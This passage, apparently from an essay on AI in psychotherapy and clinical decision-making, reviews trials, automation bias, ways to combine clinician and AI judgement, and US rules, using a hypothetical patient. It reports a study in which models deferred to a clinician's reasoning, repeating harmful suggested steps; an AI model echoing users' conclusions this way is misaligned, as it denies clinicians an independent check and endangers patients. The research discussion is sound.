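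None of these three studies reused Moore's ten messages, so they can't show whether newer models handle delusions better. The intake model that Schmidgall's team trained in 2026 still missed some simulated patients in acute danger.

### Relief of symptoms and change in relationships

The trials suggest that treatment can work without a human therapist for people with moderate symptoms who are not in crisis. Software relieved their symptoms over a few weeks or months, with clinicians or trained staff monitoring in the background. How long the relief lasts is less certain. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a meta-analysis of older systems, found an average short-term benefit of 0.29 standard deviations for both depression and anxiety. In the longer term, the benefit shrank to 0.16 for depression and 0.08 for anxiety, and the anxiety result was no longer statistically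 significant.

Some patients need a change that symptom scores don't measure, and Marta may be one of them if she is afraid to show anger. Her depression score fell during weeks when she may have been withdrawing, so a trial that measured only symptoms would count those weeks as a success.

Few trials measure how patients get on with other people. Erdem and colleagues describe one, by Vowels and colleagues, in which adults with relationship problems had either a single session with a chatbot or a writing exercise about conflict. Relationship satisfaction and coping as a couple improved by similar amounts in both groups. The chatbot was initially better at reducing a pattern in which one partner presses and the other withdraws, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. One session is too little to test whether a long relationship with a therapist changes someone, and the writing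 group had no therapist, human or AI.

Some therapists believe that only a relationship with a person can bring about such change, a claim that is therefore untested, not refuted. Others expect software to learn the whole job, but the evidence so far shows only that it can relieve symptoms under supervision, not that it can repair a rupture that took months to build. Nobody has shown how often human therapists achieve this deeper change either.

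In the Kai trial, students with high loneliness used the chatbot about twice as much as those with low loneliness, and heavier use accounted statistically for their larger drop in anxiety. Shoshani and colleagues used loneliness to predict who would benefit, but did not include it among the five outcomes they tracked. A student who felt calmer because she talked to Kai every night might then have called a friend, or might no longer have felt the need to call one.

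## Safeguards and how to divide the work

Most clinicians have to decide what work to hand over to an AI and how to keep its advice from displacing what they know about the patient.

### What each view would hand over

People who think clinical skills can't be replicated would give AI the paperwork, reference look-up and routine patient education, and leave clinicians whatever depends on their relationship with the patient. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy also leaves decisions to people, holding that a system is not functioning as a clinical tool if it generates a diagnosis or a judgement of risk with no human involved.

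Those who expect machines to learn the skills would delegate tasks one at a time, as systems receive fuller input and pass tests on it. They might let software conduct intake interviews now, with a clinician checking for missed dangers, but wait to let a system detect ruptures until it has passed tests on recordings with known outcomes.

Sceptics about clinical judgement would let a tested formula decide if it predicts readmission better than doctors do, and would allow doctors to overrule it only for facts that anyone can check, like Meehl's broken leg. This wouldn't justify letting a general-purpose model decide Marta's case, because it has no track record of predicting better than doctors.

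### Judging first, and keeping the verdict out of the prompt

The Society advises psychologists to think a case through on their own before consulting an AI whenever they can. Marta's therapist would write down how she thinks treatment is going, and why, before opening the AI's answer. The Society argues that knowing about the risk is not enough, because the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their training.

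A randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared clinicians who received an AI's opinion before giving their own diagnosis, clinicians who received it afterwards, and clinicians who had only conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than the conventional group (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

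So the trial doesn't show that judging first makes clinicians more accurate. But the clinicians in the trial were diagnosing written cases, and had no private information that an early judgement could protect.

Wrong AI advice can also lead people to abandon a correct first judgement, which is a form of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that this happened at a rate of 7% in a pathology experiment. Time pressure didn't make it more common, but seemed to make the consequences worse.

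If the therapist includes her judgement in the prompt, the AI's answer is no longer an independent second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning, and told them to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses omitted the right one, the models' lists were less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points across 21 model configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

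Good reasoning helped the models, partly because they copied the right diagnosis from it. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

The therapist should therefore type in facts and leave out her conclusion. "I was away for three weeks at two days' notice" gives the AI context it lacked, while "I think she is withdrawing" can lead it to agree. Facts and conclusions are harder to separate when the therapist describes what she perceived. "She has become polite" is partly an observation and partly an interpretation, and the therapist may have no more neutral way to describe it.

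### Asking only for the adjustment

Once the AI has answered, the therapist still has to combine its answer with her own judgment. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only for a "private information adjustment", which is how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information they have and the algorithm doesn't use. They don't give a forecast of their own.

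The algorithm predicts that the man on the ward whose daughter has broken her hip will stay four more days, and her injury adds six. If the hospital asks the doctor for a full forecast, she also has to estimate the effect of his age and test results, which the algorithm has already done. She might estimate three days for that part instead of four and answer nine. If the hospital asks only for the adjustment, she answers six, and the total is ten.

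Let X be what the recorded data imply, U what her private information adds, a her error in handling the recorded data, and b her error in judging the private information. Her full forecast is X + U + a + b. Her adjustment is U + b, and adding it to the algorithm's X gives X + U + b, which removes the error a. The paper proves a more general version of this result. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people become more erratic with the recorded data and shrinks as they become more erratic with their private information. If someone is perfectly consistent, asking for a full forecast works just as well.

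Experiments supported these predictions, but the participants were students and online workers, not clinicians. The closest other evidence is a demand-forecasting experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, where steering people towards this kind of adjustment also made them more accurate.

The method needs a clinician who has the missing context and can tell roughly what it implies. A doctor who never asked why a patient's asthma got worse won't make any adjustment for the cause. The clinician also has to know which data the algorithm used, or she may adjust for something it has already included.

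### The agreeable patient, adjusted

Suppose Marta's therapist asks the AI to rate, from 0 to 10, the risk that Marta will drop out, and it answers 3. The therapist could apply the method to this answer by listing what she knows and checking each item against the notes she pasted in.

| What the therapist has | In the AI's input? | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality, finished homework, a score down to 9 | Yes | None, because the AI has counted it |
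| The three-week absence at two days' notice | No | Raises it, given the fifth month |
| The fifth month, when Marta was courteous and then nearly left | No | Raises it |
| A sense of being managed | No | Little, because she can't say what causes it |
| Guilt about her leave | No | None, because it is evidence about the therapist |

She decides that the absence and the fifth month together add 2, which brings the estimate to 5. In the earlier example, where 5 was the right answer, she gave the advice a weight of 0.7 and ended up at 3.75. Even if she overrates the fifth month and adds 2.5, her estimate is off by only half a point.

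The higher risk is a reason not to cut back the sessions yet, though it doesn't settle what to do. The therapist keeps the weekly appointments and opens the next one by saying that a three-week break at such short notice must have been hard. If Marta says she nearly didn't come back, they can talk about it. If Marta says cheerfully that she enjoyed the break and feels better, and she disagrees with the therapist once or twice over the next few weeks, the therapist should lower her estimate of the risk again and reconsider meeting fortnightly.

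Afterwards she writes in the record why she kept the weekly sessions, including what happened in the fifth month, so that the next AI answer will be based on better notes than "brief dip, resolved".

The exercise couldn't include what Marta told her sister, or her family's rule against reproaching the bereaved, because the therapist didn't know about either. The exercise also depends on the therapist judging her own guilt honestly. She could show the list to a supervisor, who might ask whether she would have thought of the fifth month if she hadn't felt bad about leaving.

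### Handing over whole cases

A hospital can avoid combining human and AI judgements on the same case by letting the AI decide some cases alone and giving the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) tested this approach in fact-checking. Members of the public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used one experiment to choose which cases to automate, then tested the resulting policies in another.

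| Who decides | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Under the best policy, the AI decided whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. People shown these confident probabilities did worse than if they had followed them. When the AI put the chance at 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. Showing them the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

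In the revised version, the researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. People would get a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and people and the AI together would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence is riskier when context is missing. Suppose 100 patients have notes like Marta's, and 90 are recovering while 10 are withdrawing, but nothing in the AI's input distinguishes the two groups. An AI that reports a 90% probability that each patient is recovering is perfectly calibrated. A clinic that automated confident cases would move all 100 to fortnightly sessions, and no therapist would review the 10 who are withdrawing. A clinic could instead divide the work by task, as Cross and colleagues do, or first check for which patients clinicians' judgements add information, as Alur's team did with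 bleeding patients.

An AI can also withhold its prediction in some cases and leave the decision to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure in nine American states. When the AI withheld a prediction, they saw a message to make their own assessment. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians more often missed a condition the patient had (a false negative), perhaps because some took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

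In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) designed recommendations around the mistakes people were likely to make. Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together decide better than either alone. A review they cite found it in only 16 of the 53 articles that reported accuracy for the person, the AI system and the two together. In their simulated hiring task, the best design assumed that people would follow the algorithm only when unsure, and people using it did better than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone. To build such a system for therapy, a developer would need to know when therapists are wrong, which few clinics record.

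### Two people and an AI

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Neither person receives the AI's advice, so neither has to work out how far to trust it.

If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, the tree gives the right answer with probability pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp. When p and q are both 0.8, this probability is 0.896.

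In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, containing over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. They simulated the tree by pairing people's unaided answers. The tree was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

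| When the first person and the AI disagree | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who gets the AI's advice | Adopts it 34% of the time | Rejects it 80% of the time |
| Second person in the tree | Sides with the AI 71% of the time | Sides against it 47% of the time |

The tree did better because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who received its advice were too slow to change their minds. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than advice. Missing context leads to such errors, and the second person may lack the context too.

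Suppose Marta's therapist thinks she is withdrawing, the AI disagrees, and a colleague breaks the tie by reading the notes. Imagine that in cases like this the therapist is right 80% of the time, and anyone who relies on the notes is right 30% of the time. If the colleague reads the notes as the AI does, the AI's answer will always prevail over that of the therapist, the only person with the deciding information, and accuracy will fall from 80% to 30%. This way of breaking ties suits a skin image that two dermatologists can both examine. For Marta, the colleague would have to meet her, or talk to the therapist first and lose some independence.

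### Why another reader can't restore what is missing

Many clinics plan to have a professional check AI text before anyone acts on it, but a professional who sees only that text can't reliably catch errors caused by missing context. Suppose another patient, Ana, has notes identical to Marta's but has never come close to leaving and is simply better. The AI writes the same answer about both, so a reader who has only that answer must reach the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one of them. Adding more readers or a second AI doesn't help if they have no other information.

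In the earlier algebra, the right answer was X + U and the AI's advice depended only on X. No reader of that advice can bring the expected squared error below v, the variance of U, however expert she is.

Such a reader can still catch other mistakes. She may notice that a plan contradicts a guideline, or that a summary includes a claim the notes don't support. She may also realise that the answer leaves out whether treatment was interrupted, but to find out she has to check the file or ask the therapist or Marta.

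### Rules on independent review and AI therapy

American law relies heavily on review by a professional. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so is not subject to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules, if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations.

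The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is nonbinding guidance. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the clinician any missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA previously placed this limit under a different condition and still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

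A warning about missing data works only for inputs the developer expected. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure reports whether the record lacks anything it needs. A developer is unlikely to list a therapist's sudden leave among the required inputs. A therapist who reviewed the basis of the AI's answer about Marta would find it sound because the answer fits the notes.

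Giving software more context can also bring it under the FDA's device rules. Software that analyses medical images or a continuous signal, such as readings from a glucose monitor, still counts as a device even if a professional can review its reasoning.

Some states restrict AI therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025, and since January 2026 California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

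The Illinois law largely follows the view that therapy must remain with people. Its ban on using AI to detect emotions appears to rule out some of the voice and video tools that others hope will supply missing context. Its review requirement protects clients best when the reviewer knows them. A licensed employee approving plans for clients she has never met would not know to reject fortnightly sessions for Marta because of the fifth month, as Marta's own therapist could.
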